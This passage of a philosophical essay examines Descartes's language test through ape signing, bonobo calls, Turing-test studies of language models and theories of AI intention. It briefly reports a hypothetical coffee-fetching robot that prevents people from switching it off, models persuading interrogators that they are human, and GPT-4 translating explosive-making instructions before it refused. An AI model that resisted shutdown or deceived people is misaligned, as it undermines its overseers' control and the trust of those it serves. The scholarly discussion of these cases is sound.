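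Nim fails Descartes's standard because he copied remarks instead of answering them. But he plainly wanted the orange and kept signing to get it, unlike the brain-damaged woman who completed "roses are red" and never seemed to want anything by it.

Kanzi, a bonobo, picked up his first symbols as an infant while researchers were trying to teach them to his adoptive mother. He communicated by touching symbols on a keyboard, but he also seemed to follow spoken English. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues tested this in *Language Comprehension in Ape and Child* (1993). They gave Kanzi, then eight, and a two-year-old girl 660 spoken requests, many of them too odd for either to have learned the right response by habit. In a large share of the trials the speaker was out of sight, so Kanzi could not follow her glances. He carried out about 72% correctly and the girl about 66%.

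Some requests differed only in word order. One was to make the toy dog bite the toy snake, and another was to make the snake bite the dog. Kanzi often got such pairs right, which suggests that he used word order as well as word meanings. But he did badly when asked for two objects at once, often bringing just one, and the girl did much better. The linguist Robert Truswell has argued that Kanzi did not group words into phrases as people do. Forgetting the other object might also explain his mistakes, though the girl had to remember two objects as well.

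### What a bonobo's "peep" means

Nim and Kanzi learned human communication systems from humans. If wild apes combined their own calls into new meanings, it would be harder to attribute the result to training. The important property is compositionality, which means that an expression's parts and the way they are combined determine its meaning. Compositionality allows human speech to be unbounded, because without it every new message would need a new signal.

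Compositionality can be trivial, with each part adding a separate fact. Berthet (2025), in *Bonobo vocal communication and the evolution of compositionality*, gives the example of a "blond dancer", who is blond and is a dancer. In "bad dancer", "bad" modifies "dancer" rather than adding a second fact about the person, since a bad dancer may be a good person. An animal that gave a danger call followed by a food call might just be reporting two things. If one call changed the meaning of the other, the combination would be closer to grammar.

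Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025), in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, claimed to have found three combinations of this second kind. Bonobos can't tell us what their calls mean, so Berthet followed wild bonobos in the Democratic Republic of Congo and recorded the circumstances of about 700 calls. According to Scientific American's *Bonobos’ Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language*, she noted about 300 details for each call, such as whether the caller was feeding and what the others did next. The team used these details to map the calls, placing those made in similar circumstances close together. Linguists map the meanings of words in a similar way, using the other words that appear around them.

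The researchers used the map to gloss the "peep" as "I would like to" and the "whistle" as "let's stay together". A peep followed by a whistle occurred in tense social moments such as dominance displays, although adding the two glosses together would not suggest this. A call glossed as "pay attention to me" and one glossed as "I am excited" also combined into an apparent signal of distress.

Even if the map is accurate, the combinations might not be compositional. The linguist Shane Steinert-Threlkeld suggested to Scientific American that they could be idioms, like "break a leg", whose meaning speakers learn as a whole. Klinedinst (2025), in *Compositionality in human and animal communication*, argues that someone who knows the word "mopper" and understands "bad mopper" the first time she hears it must be using a rule. Berthet and colleagues found no rule that held across the combinations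 they studied, and they did not test any new ones. Researchers in Japan did test a new combination on wild tits, by replacing the second half of the birds' mobbing call with the equivalent call of another species. The tits responded much as they do to their own call. Klinedinst objects that the foreign call may sound enough like a mobbing call to trigger the response without any rule.

Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026), in *Structure without semantics*, doubt that the bonobo map shows anything. They replaced the details of every call with random ones, which left no meaning to find, and ran the main steps of the original analysis on the result. The analysis reported a pattern by mistake in 34.5% of the runs, and in 84.3% when they kept the gaps in the data in their original places, whereas a sound method should do so about 5% of the time. Part of the problem is that the combinations were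 rare, with 5 to 18 recordings of each.

They then shuffled the names of the calls in the real data 10,000 times and rebuilt the map after each shuffle. In 26% of the shuffles, the calls separated at least as well as they had under their true names. That removes most of the support for the three combinations, but it doesn't show that bonobos lack compositionality. The shuffling included the single calls too, and it would be surprising if bonobos used peeps and whistles in the same circumstances, so the data may be too noisy to reveal real differences.

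Whether pairs of calls have their own meanings makes little difference to the question of range. Berthet and colleagues recorded seven single calls and nineteen pairs, or 26 signals in all. Even if every pair had its own meaning, these signals would let a bonobo say at most 26 things, far fewer than a person can say.

### Asking for an orange

Nim's sixteen signs asking for an orange would not have impressed Descartes, because they look like a longer version of the magpie's "good day". The same objection applies to Kanzi, because researchers classed about 96% of what he said on his keyboard as requests.

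But people make requests all the time, and nobody concludes that they have no thoughts. Descartes can accept this, as he could for the hungry man who asks for bread, because people also say things unrelated to their wants. The other 4% of Kanzi's messages therefore matter, because even a few real comments would put Kanzi in the same position as people. Those messages are also the hardest to classify. When an ape looks at a ball and touches the symbol for "ball", an observer has to judge whether it is commenting on the ball or asking for it.

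If trained signs are only requests, that suggests the animals lack language, but not that they lack agency. An animal that hopes for an orange and does what has worked before to get one has a goal and a means to it. Someone could still argue, following Sterelny, that the animal is acting on a drive rather than a desire. Researchers can test this by blocking the usual means and seeing whether the animal tries another, or by rewarding it for holding back, as Brecht and colleagues did. An animal doesn't need to know many signs to make a choice, because a crow that can either call or keep quiet already has two options.

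Only humans have so far clearly shown that they can combine signs by rule into new messages without limit, understand new combinations at once, and use them to discuss things that nobody present wants or fears. Descartes was right that this difference is large, and probably right that it is a difference in kind. But he wrongly assumed that animals would tell us their thoughts if they had any. Kanzi understood hundreds of new English sentences, but most of his own messages were a single symbol long, so judging his mind by those messages would have missed most of what he understood.

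## Machines that pass Descartes's language test

Unlike Nim and Kanzi, who wanted things but had few signs for saying so, language models can reply to almost anything but may not want anything. Descartes believed that no machine could reply in this way, and for three centuries nobody could build one to test his belief. In 1950 the English mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game for judging such a machine if one were built.

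### Turing's copy of Descartes

Turing started from a party game. An interrogator sends written questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. In the version most researchers have since adopted, the interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and says which is the person. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning.

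The game closely resembles Descartes's language test, which Turing probably knew. In his 1949 lecture *The Mind of Mechanical Man*, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson summarised both of Descartes's tests with approval. Turing owned a copy and quoted a different passage from it in his own paper. Abramson (2011), in *Descartes’ influence on Turing*, describes finding a pencil line in that copy beside the summary of Descartes, drawn so hard that it dented five pages. The mark doesn't prove that Turing got his idea from Descartes. A year before the lecture, Turing had already described a game in which a chess player tries to tell whether the opponent is a person or a program that somebody is working through on paper. Descartes may have helped him move from a test based on chess to one based on conversation.

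Descartes and Turing seem to have designed their tests for different purposes. Descartes treated apt speech as a sign of a mind, and Chomsky compares Descartes's test to using litmus to detect acid. Turing called the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and offered his game to replace it with a question people could settle.

Abramson thinks this contrast is too sharp. He argues that Turing also required a thinking machine to be unpredictable, even to someone who knew its program, and expected any machine that won the game to meet this requirement. Turing wrote that giving a machine a form its makers had planned would be "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside it. That would rule out the machine with a list of conversations that Block described thirty years later. On this reading, Turing also took conversation as evidence of something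 inside the machine, though not of a soul.

Abramson may state the requirement more firmly than Turing held it, because the evidence for it is a set of scattered remarks, some of them tentative. In a 1952 discussion, for example, Turing said only that one "might be tempted" to define thinking as the mental processes we don't understand. If he did hold the requirement, language models seem to meet it. Engineers can read every weight in a model, but they generally have to run it to find out how it will answer a new question.

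### Five minutes of conversation

The first programs to hold conversations were simple. ELIZA, which the American computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, looked for keywords in a person's remark and turned it back as a question, as a psychotherapist might. From 1991, expert judges tested such programs in a yearly contest, the Loebner Prize. According to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), the contest ended in 2020 without awarding its grand prize. In 2023, Jannai and colleagues ran a public online game in which people chatted briefly with either a person or a language model. Players who were chatting with a model recognised it as a machine 60% of the time.

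Each player in that game met only one partner, so they had nobody to compare it with. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, returned to Turing's three-party arrangement. Their interrogators exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. Jones and Bergen ran the experiment with nearly 300 participants in two separate groups, one of students and one of people recruited online.

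They gave some of the models a "persona" prompt, which told the model to write like a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Other models received only brief instructions about the game. Interrogators chose the machine as the human at these rates:

| System | Persona prompt | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 38% |
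| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% |
| ELIZA | no | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% |

Jones and Bergen released these results in 2025 and published a peer-reviewed version in 2026. According to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, this was the first study using Turing's method in which people judged models human as often as they judged real people human. All the models in the table are now well behind the best ones.

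An interrogator who could tell nothing at all would choose the machine half the time, so ELIZA's 23% shows how undemanding five minutes of chat can be. Suppose that an interrogator recognises the machine for certain in a share *d* of the conversations and guesses in the rest. He will then choose the machine by mistake in this share of them:

(1 − d) ÷ 2

For ELIZA this equals 0.23, so *d* is 0.54. On this rough model, interrogators recognized ELIZA, a keyword program from 1966, as a machine in only a little over half of their conversations with it.

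Guessing doesn't explain GPT-4.5's 73%. Even a perfect imitation of a person would score only 50%, so the interrogators must have noticed real differences between the model and the person and misread them. They probably expected a machine to be polite and well informed, so they took slang and ignorance as signs of a human being. Jones said that with the right prompts, models can show the same "tone, directness, humor and fallibility" as people. An earlier program, Eugene Goostman, similarly exploited its judges' expectations by posing as a thirteen-year-old from Odesa writing in his second language.

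GPT-4o's score matters more for Descartes's purposes. Without a persona, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA. Yet if asked why ice floats, GPT-4o will give an explanation, while ELIZA will reply with something like "Why do you ask?" The interrogators therefore can't have been judging how well the replies fitted their own remarks. A machine can fail Turing's test by answering too well, and GPT-4o presumably gave itself away by its style.

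Descartes required a machine only to reply appropriately, not to fool anyone. The best evidence that language models reply appropriately comes from ordinary use. People ask them questions about tax, grief, poetry and broken boilers, many worded in ways nobody has used before, and the replies usually address what they asked.

### Parts and conversations

Descartes defended the no-mechanism claim by arguing that a body would need a separate arrangement of parts for each thing it did. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion weights. The earlier calculation gave about 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of five remarks, which is more than 10³⁸ for every weight. Nobody can check the model's replies to all of them, but anyone can pick a sequence and try it, and the reply will usually fit. The model produces its replies by arithmetic that a person could in principle do, very slowly, on cogwheels like Pascal's.

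So the no-mechanism claim is false as Descartes stated it. The mistakes that models make don't rescue it, though they invent books and court cases and can lose track of a long conversation. Descartes counted the speech of people he called mad, so the man who thinks he is made of glass passes his test. A model that invents a court case when someone asks for a precedent has at least given an answer that fits the request.

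A better reply is that models learned to talk from text written by people, so a model may display only those people's intelligence, just as Block's machine displayed only its programmers' intelligence. But Block's programmers had foreseen every conversation, whereas a model composes replies to remarks that no one foresaw. People also learn to talk from other people. The origin of a model's speech still weakens it as evidence, because human writing is full of expressions of desire, intention and regret, and a model trained to continue such writing will produce them whether or not it has any desires.

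Readers of Descartes disagree about how he would have reacted to a machine that passed his test. Abramson reports that Cottingham thinks Descartes would have had to give up the test. Keith Gunderson, an American philosopher, thought Descartes would sooner have said that a generous God had given the inventor an extra soul to go with his machine. Abramson adds that a maker who can build one talking machine can copy it, so Descartes could not have dismissed it as a freak case. Copying also makes Gunderson's suggestion awkward, because each copy would need a soul for as long as it ran, and a company may run thousands of copies of one model at once and stop them whenever demand falls.

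### Is a prompt a stimulus?

Chomsky's followers can also grant that a machine talks aptly but deny that it uses language creatively in his sense, which requires speech to be stimulus-free, unbounded and appropriate all at once. Carchidi argues that models fail on all three counts. *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’*, a manuscript of 2026, extends the argument to agents. Its title comes from a contrast that Chomsky attributes to Descartes's tradition, in which circumstances compel a machine but can incline a person to speak without compelling them.

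Carchidi argues that a language model lacks stimulus-freedom because it produces an output when it receives an input, and that output is a likely continuation of the input. The model also will not decide to stay silent, change how it generates words or start a conversation unless someone has instructed it to. Carchidi allows that developers can make a model choose the second or third most likely word, but this only adds chance to a process that still depends on the input.

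*‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* links this to Chomsky's complaint that Skinner could identify what in a painting had prompted a viewer's remark only after hearing the remark. The manuscript argues that this difficulty does not arise with a language model, because an observer can identify the prompt in advance and predict that an output will follow, without knowing anything about the user's mood or the subject.

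The two predictions are about different things, however. Skinner could also have predicted that a viewer would say something when a friend asked her about the painting, but he couldn't have predicted what she would say. A language model asked to comment on the same painting may mention the Dutch school, the heavy frame or the light on the water, and nobody could tell which by studying the painting. To predict the comment, one would need the model's weights and the random numbers it uses to pick words. By the standard that Chomsky applied to Skinner, the painting doesn't control the model's remark either.

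A defender of Carchidi can say that the model's weights, random numbers and prompt together determine its reply, while nobody has shown that anything determines a person's. This is true, but engineers can inspect the model completely, which they can't do with a person. Spinoza's warning applies, since our failure to find the causes of a remark is weak evidence that it has none.

Carchidi's third fact concerns refraining and initiating, which have more to do with the will. All three of his facts could be true of a clerk at a station enquiry desk during working hours. She replies when asked, her replies are the kind one would expect, and she doesn't fall silent or raise subjects of her own. It would be absurd to conclude from this that she doesn't use language creatively.

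Carchidi could reply that the clerk can refuse and a model cannot. The distinction is reasonable, but nobody could draw it from her behaviour at the desk. We believe she can refuse because we have seen clerks go home, pick quarrels and ignore questions. Some people lack part of this freedom. The Russian neuropsychologist Alexander Luria described patients with damage towards the front of the brain who could answer simple questions but rarely spoke unprompted. Their initiative was clearly impaired, but they still understood questions and meant their answers.

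Carchidi mentions that chatbots also decline requests that their developers consider illegal or unethical, and he attributes this to their training. A refusal is still an output, but a model can also produce no text. At every step it assigns a probability to a marker that ends its turn, and if the program selects that marker first, the reply is empty. Saying nothing is therefore one of the things a model can do. The dispute is over whether it ever *decides* to do so, and Carchidi assumes the answer in his list.

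A more substantial difference is that people can speak first. A clerk with no customers goes on thinking, and may turn to a colleague and complain about the heating, whereas a chatbot's network does no computing between messages. But the inability to speak first can't be what makes a chatbot unfree, because a developer can easily add this ability without making the machine free. Some companion robots for old people start talking when a camera detects someone moving, and nobody would take this as a sign of free will.

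### New sentences and new thoughts

Carchidi accepts that models can combine words in an unlimited variety of ways, which he calls weak unboundedness. He says that people have a stronger kind because they use language as an instrument of thought and self-expression, and he gives several reasons to doubt that models do the same.

Some of these reasons concern learning. Children acquire a language from limited experience and seem disposed to make only certain kinds of generalisation. Language models see vastly more text and are less selective. Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model released in 2019, on "impossible" languages, whose rules no human language follows, such as one that places a marker a fixed number of words after the verb. GPT-2 learned these languages to some extent, though less well than English. This is a reason to doubt that models learn as children do. It has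 little bearing on whether a speaker's sentences express thoughts, because a Martian who had learned English by a strange method might still mean what he said.

Dentella and colleagues asked three models whether sentences were grammatical. The models were barely more accurate than chance, and they changed their answers. Hu and colleagues replied that people and models had not done the same task. This dispute bears on whether models know grammar as people do. People can talk perfectly well and still be poor at judging sentences in the abstract.

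By 2026 some models had produced results that were new to everybody. *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* cites an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős about how often a single distance can occur among points in a plane. It's hard to describe this as merely recombining words, since most recombinations of mathematical words are false or meaningless. The manuscript instead counts the disproof as productivity, the power to generate new structures, and says that the model would still not be free even if it understood that the disproof was correct.

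This is a large concession, because if a machine could understand a new proof and still fail the test of creativity, the test no longer has much to do with thought, which Descartes wanted it to detect. The argument then depends entirely on whether the prompt compels the output, but a person also responds to a prompt when she solves a problem because her supervisor set it.

### Appropriate by training

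On the third feature, Carchidi objects that models learned to be appropriate because developers rewarded outputs that people preferred, so their replies serve a goal that somebody else set. He calls this functional appropriateness, and contrasts it with human speech, which fits a situation without being caused by it and without having to serve a particular purpose. He adds that a model's replies aren't appropriate at all after only the first stage of training, since otherwise developers wouldn't need to train it further.

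Much of a language model's ability to write something that fits what came before is there before any later training. A model that has only learned to continue text will often follow a question with three more, as in an exam paper. That doesn't help someone who wants an answer, but it is a sensible way to continue the page. Further training teaches the model which kind of text its users want.

People also learn what is appropriate from others' approval and disapproval. A child who asks a guest how much he weighs gets a stern look and eventually stops asking. Nobody thinks her later tact belongs to her parents. Serving a purpose isn't a fault in human speech either. Someone who asks for the time has a purpose, and so does someone who answers "five to" to end the conversation.

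Carchidi's point is stronger if it is about whose purpose the words serve. According to *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’*, a model can only function or malfunction by the standards of the people using it. When the woman lies about the time, her words fail the man's purpose and serve hers. If a model gives the wrong time, we usually call it an error, because we know of no purpose of the model's own that the answer served. But defining every unwanted output as a malfunction doesn't show that the model has no such purpose. To find out, an observer would have to check whether its wrong answers consistently brought about some result, and whether the model found other ways to bring about that result when those answers stopped working.

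Carchidi leaves open the possibility that a silicon machine could speak creatively. He can imagine one that, once built, would act without prompts and need no human repairs to keep it in touch with reality. But he thinks it nearly self-defeating to look for creativity in a machine whose conversations people have arranged. The same worry applies to any laboratory study of human speakers, since the experimenter arranges those conversations too, yet psychologists have learned a good deal from such studies.

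### Explaining how speech fits

Part of this dispute is more about linguistics than machines. Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that language models are themselves theories of language and refute Chomsky's approach. Carchidi answers that a theory of language must address its creative use, which language models neither identify nor explain. In July 2026 *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published a commentary with nearly the opposite view, that language models are the first workable scientific models of creative language use.

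That view could be right even if no language model is free. A scientific model doesn't need every property of the thing it represents. Meteorologists, for example, learn about storms from simulations that contain no actual water. The greatest mystery for Chomsky's tradition has been how speech can fit a situation that doesn't dictate it. *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* argues that even a complete map of the processes inside a speaker would not explain this. But a language model is a physical system whose internal processes produce fitting replies, and researchers can record and alter those processes to see when the replies stop making sense. So there must be at least one causal explanation of how replies can fit a situation, though people may achieve this differently.

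Language models are less help in explaining why a speaker says one apt thing and not another, which is the other half of Chomsky's mystery. A model selects its words roughly as the man does who thinks of four sensible replies and rolls a die to choose among them. Studying models may show how a speaker could come up with the four replies, but it won't show whether someone who chooses among them for a reason is doing something that no weighted die could do.

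### Models left without a task

In 2025, Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist in Vienna, tested what six models from four companies would do without a task. He put each one in a loop that saved its notes and fed its output back to it. In 18 runs, he saw three patterns: models planned and carried out projects, ran experiments on their own thinking, or wrote about what kind of thing they were. Some models followed the same pattern in every run. If the prompt controlled what a model says, we wouldn't expect such distinct patterns without a task.

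Anthropic reported a more striking case in May 2025 in the system card, or technical report, for Claude Opus 4. Its researchers connected two copies of the model and started the conversation with a line such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of these conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had moved to cosmic unity, and in many the copies were exchanging thanks, Sanskrit words, emoji or blank messages.

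*‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* argues that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is poor evidence of what agents do by themselves, because somebody started the agents' loop. Within days, agents there had written over 120,000 posts, including some about founding a religion called Crustafarianism. But people had registered the agents and directed them to post on particular subjects, and a timer prompted them to return.

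The objection has less force against Anthropic's conversations between copies of Claude. Starting the loop explains why the copies wrote anything, but not why they so often wrote about cosmic unity when they were only invited to do as they liked. The explanation for that must lie largely in their weights. So the prompt alone did not control the subject, and in that limited sense the conversations were stimulus-free.

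But they were not varied, and the repetition suggests a mechanical explanation. Each copy reads what the other has just written and tends to continue with the same theme. If every message made the spiritual theme a fifth more prominent than the one before, thirty messages would make it more than two hundred times as prominent, enough to turn a passing remark into the whole conversation. Similar feedback makes a microphone howl when it is too close to its loudspeaker, so the repetition may not reflect any inclination toward the theme.

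To tell an inclination from this kind of feedback, we would want to see whether the copies returned to the subject when something else required their attention. In Anthropic's automated tests, about 13% of conversations reached the same state within 50 turns even when the model had been assigned a task or a role. The model evidently drifts there even against instructions, but the figure doesn't show whether it would try to return after an interruption.

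## Philosophical arguments about whether language models have intentions

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can intend anything, partly because they disagree about what an intention is. Anthropic's copies of Claude kept drifting towards one subject, but this does not mean they intended to discuss it.

Suppose a translator lets a program answer her messages. A client asks when he will get his bill, and the program replies, "I will send the invoice tomorrow." The client would read the same sentence whether the program was a chatbot without tools or a language agent. The chatbot cannot send email and does no computing between messages. The language agent keeps notes and can use the translator's calendar and email, and its software starts the model again whenever a calendar entry falls due.

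### What an intention does

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argues that an intention settles what to do. Once the translator has decided to send the invoice tomorrow, she stops weighing tomorrow against Friday. Her intention also persists, so she won't reopen the matter unless something relevant changes, such as the client going bankrupt. And it shapes her other plans. She has to work out the means, such as finding the client's address, and she can't accept an invitation that would keep her away from her computer all day. A desire constrains her much less. She may want to send the invoice tomorrow and also want to spend the whole day at the beach, but she cannot sensibly intend both if she thinks they clash.

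People can intend to do things that they are unable to do. If the translator's internet connection is going to fail overnight, she can still intend this evening to send the invoice, and tomorrow she will try. So the chatbot's lack of email doesn't by itself show that it lacks the intention. A better reason for doubt is that nothing will ever lead it to try. After it replies, the only trace of its commitment is a sentence in the transcript. If the client complains the next day, the chatbot will read that sentence and probably apologise, but if he doesn't write, nothing will happen. The sentence does constrain what the chatbot writes later in the same conversation, so perhaps it has a commitment about what to say, but that is very different from a commitment to send an invoice.

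The agent does better, because it makes a calendar entry for nine o'clock, and at nine the software runs the model, which reads the entry and sends the invoice. An email program with a "send later" button can do that too, and nobody thinks the button gives it intentions. But the agent can also respond when circumstances change. If the message bounces, the email program only reports a failure, whereas the agent may search old letters for another address. If the client has already paid, a good agent will drop the plan. If the translator asks it that evening to delete the client's file, it will point out that it needs the file in the morning. An agent that reliably did all this would have something that plays the role Bratman gave to intentions.

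People rely on diaries too, which weakens the objection that the commitment is in the calendar and not in the agent. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to know, and argued that his notebook is part of his memory. The agent depends on its notes in much the same way. If the translator replaced the model with another company's, the new model would read the entry and send the invoice. So if there is an intention here, it seems to belong to the whole arrangement of model, notes and software. Similarly, an office's plan to move can outlast the people who made it.

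### Meaning something by a sentence

Paul Grice's account covers saying that one will send the invoice, whereas Bratman's covers sending it. If the translator left her calendar open where the client would see it, he would learn that the invoice was coming, but she wouldn't have told him. According to Grice's paper *Meaning* (1957), she tells him if she wants him to believe it, wants him to recognise that she wants this, and wants that recognition to be part of his reason for believing it.

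A sentence can have a meaning even if the person who utters it doesn't mean anything by it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, illustrate this distinction with the example of someone who pronounces French sentences without knowing any French. Likewise, a client who receives the message "I will send the invoice tomorrow" from a chatbot can understand the English sentence whether or not the chatbot meant anything by it.

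*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute about whether models have communicative intentions. Montemayor argued that GPT-3 had none because it had no communicative goals and could not take part in an activity with a shared purpose. Attah has replied that models may have such intentions in a weak sense, meaning "degrees of freedom within a system of choices". This seems too weak, since it would also cover the program that prints random sentences about Ann and Bob. Freire and colleagues also doubt that a wide range of possible outputs is enough.

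How a speaker responds to a misunderstanding is better evidence. Suppose the client answers, "So I'll have it on Friday?" A speaker who wanted him to expect it tomorrow will correct him, and a chatbot normally will too. Primatologists treat it as evidence of intention when a chimpanzee keeps gesturing until the other animal does the right thing, so the chatbot's correction should count for something. But the chatbot learned from a vast number of conversations in which people corrected one another, so we would expect it to write the correction whether or not it cared what the client believed. The correction is therefore weak evidence by itself, and we also need to know what it depends on.

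### A test for what an agent intended

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test of this kind. Under their test, an agent intended an outcome if it would have had no reason to act had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. Alice wouldn't bother to water her plants if they were certain to grow anyway, so when she waters them she intends them to grow.

In the invoice example, suppose the agent assigns 10 points to the client having the invoice and -1 to sending an email. The email also makes the client's phone buzz, to which the agent assigns 0.

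| Situation | Value of sending | Value of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 9 | 0 |
| The client gets the invoice either way | 9 | 10 |
| The client's phone buzzes either way | 9 | 0 |

If the client were certain to get the invoice anyway, doing nothing would be at least as good as sending it, so the agent intended him to have it. If his phone were certain to buzz anyway, the agent would have as much reason to send the email as before, so the buzz was a side effect. Ward and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a more serious case, in which Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, since he would have lit the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

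In general, let Y be a set of outcomes of the agent's action. The agent intended them if

expected value of the action ≤ expected value of an alternative, with Y fixed as the action would have made it

and no smaller set would do. The second condition is there for people who act for several reasons. Suppose Alice gives money to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to pay less tax. Each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs her 6, so giving is worth 12 − 6 = 6. If she could have one of the benefits without giving, keeping her money would be worth only 4, and she would still give. With two of them guaranteed, keeping it would be worth 8. Any two benefits are therefore enough to remove her reason, and since each of the three belongs to such a pair, she intended them all. She also gets the charity's newsletter, which is worth nothing to her. It belongs to no smallest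 set, so she didn't intend to get it.

The definition also counts necessary means as intended. The agent intends to find the client's address, because it would skip that step if it already had the address. Ward and colleagues give the example of a coffee-fetching robot that has to stop people from switching it off before the coffee is ready. The robot intends to stop them, although nobody asked it to and it does not value staying on for its own sake.

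Nobody can look up how many points an outcome is worth to a language model, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural test in which an observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system's behaviour changes. In their trial with GPT-4, a user said he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it told him to chew one. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to get him medical help.

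Another trial shows how the behavioural version can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Because its behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make a bomb. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may instead have alerted the model to what the text was about, or changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless. In either case, the sentence did more than guarantee the outcome. This problem is hard to avoid with a chatbot, because an experimenter can tell it that an outcome is guaranteed only by adding words, which may have other effects.

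The invoice example raises a similar difficulty. If the client mentions that the invoice has arrived, the chatbot without tools will stop promising to send it. Under the behavioural version of the definition, this suggests that the chatbot had intended to get the invoice to him. The full definition also requires an agent to believe it can influence what it intends. To apply it, we would have to know whether the chatbot in some sense believes it can send email, which we can't learn from its promise.

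The behavioural version also applies to many systems. A thermostat leaves the boiler off when the sun has warmed the room, so it would count as having intended to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition may cover any system that adapts, and think it fits better the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. They also distinguish the intention with which an agent acts from an intention for the future. Their test can therefore help explain why the agent sent the invoice at nine, but we still need something like Bratman's account to determine whether it intended, the evening before, to send it.

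### Goals of one's own

According to an argument in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, neither the chatbot nor the agent has intentions. The argument starts from the work of J. L. Austin and John Searle, who treated speaking as a kind of action. When the translator writes that she will send the invoice tomorrow, for example, she makes a promise. Most philosophers of action hold that nobody acts without intending something. If an intention must serve a goal one has set oneself, and language models have only the goals that people give them, then they have no intentions, and so they neither act nor speak.

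Kant contrasted a watch with a living thing. A watchmaker builds a watch for his own purpose, and it cannot replace a broken wheel, whereas a tree makes and repairs its own parts. Even a bacterium can succeed or fail at staying alive, a goal that nobody assigned to it. By this standard, the agent that sends the invoice is like the watch, because the translator wants the client to have his bill and the agent is only her means of sending it.

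One reply is that employees carry out other people's goals and still intend to do so. A clerk who sends an invoice because his manager told him to has still committed himself to sending it. The Kantian can answer that the clerk took on the task for reasons of his own, such as his wages, whereas the agent has only the instruction. This is a real difference in why the clerk has the intention, but it doesn't show that an intention requires such reasons. If the agent looks for a new address when the first one fails and turns down requests that would get in the way, it is doing what we would expect of a clerk who intended to send the invoice, whatever his motives.

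### Having something at stake

Birhane and McGann (2024) base their argument in *Large Models of What?* on the purpose of language. They belong to the enactive school of cognitive science, which starts from the fact that living bodies are always at risk of falling apart and must act to keep going. They think people use language to manage the tensions of doing things together, so it requires a body, participation in a shared activity, and "precarity", which means having something to lose. The translator's promise has all three. She needs the money to eat, she and the client are maintaining a working relationship, and he may not hire her again if she breaks her word, whereas nothing bad will happen to the chatbot if the invoice never comes.

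Part of Birhane and McGann's evidence is that somebody asks for clarification about every 84 seconds in ordinary conversation, while they think models rarely do. But developers could train a model to ask for clarification more often, and this wouldn't give it anything to lose.

Birhane and McGann also give the example of "algospeak". On social media, where automatic filters may hide posts that mention death, people have started writing "unalive" instead of "dead" because they urgently want to talk about such subjects. Birhane and McGann allow that a model might swap words if prompted, but doubt that it would do so to keep a conversation going. If models felt such pressure, they argue, we would probably already see them steering conversations towards what they "want" to talk about. Claude's drift towards spiritual themes, which Anthropic reported a year later, resembles the behaviour they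 said was missing. Feedback may explain the drift, so it doesn't refute their argument, but they can no longer simply point to the absence of such behaviour.

It is also unclear why an agent should need to have something at stake in each of its intentions. A robot vacuum cleaner keeps itself going by returning to its charger before its battery runs out, which is more than the invoice agent does. Yet the vacuum cleaner seems no better a candidate for having intentions. Birhane and McGann could answer that the vacuum cleaner doesn't fall apart when its battery is flat, and that it never produced its own parts. But then they are in effect requiring an agent to be alive, as Barandiaran and colleagues do, and will persuade only those who already accept that requirement. Birhane and McGann do leave open the possibility that engineers will one day build artificial linguistic agents.

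### Taking the behaviour at face value

Daniel Dennett thought that people look for the wrong thing when they ask whether a machine really has intentions. We can predict a chess program's moves from its physics or design, but it is usually far easier to suppose that it wants to protect its queen and ask what a sensible player would do next. Dennett called this the intentional stance. Freire and colleagues describe it as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about what the program is really like. Dennett often went further, as in *True Believers* (1981), where he argued that having beliefs is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts.

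The stance gives different results for the two programs. If the client assumes that the chatbot intends to send the invoice, he will expect an email tomorrow and won't get one. He could predict its behavior better by assuming that it will write whatever a helpful assistant might write. If he assumes that the agent intends to send the invoice, he will correctly predict the email, and also what the agent will do if his address has changed. Nobody could predict this in practice by tracing the model's billions of weights. So Dennett can attribute the intention to the agent but not to the chatbot, although they wrote the same sentence.

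Critics answer that successful prediction isn't enough, because Block's machine with its list of conversations would be as easy to predict in this way as a person. If it also matters how a system produces its behaviour, we would have to find out whether one lasting state in the invoice agent caused the search for a new address, the refusal to delete the file, and the email at nine, or whether each had a separate cause.

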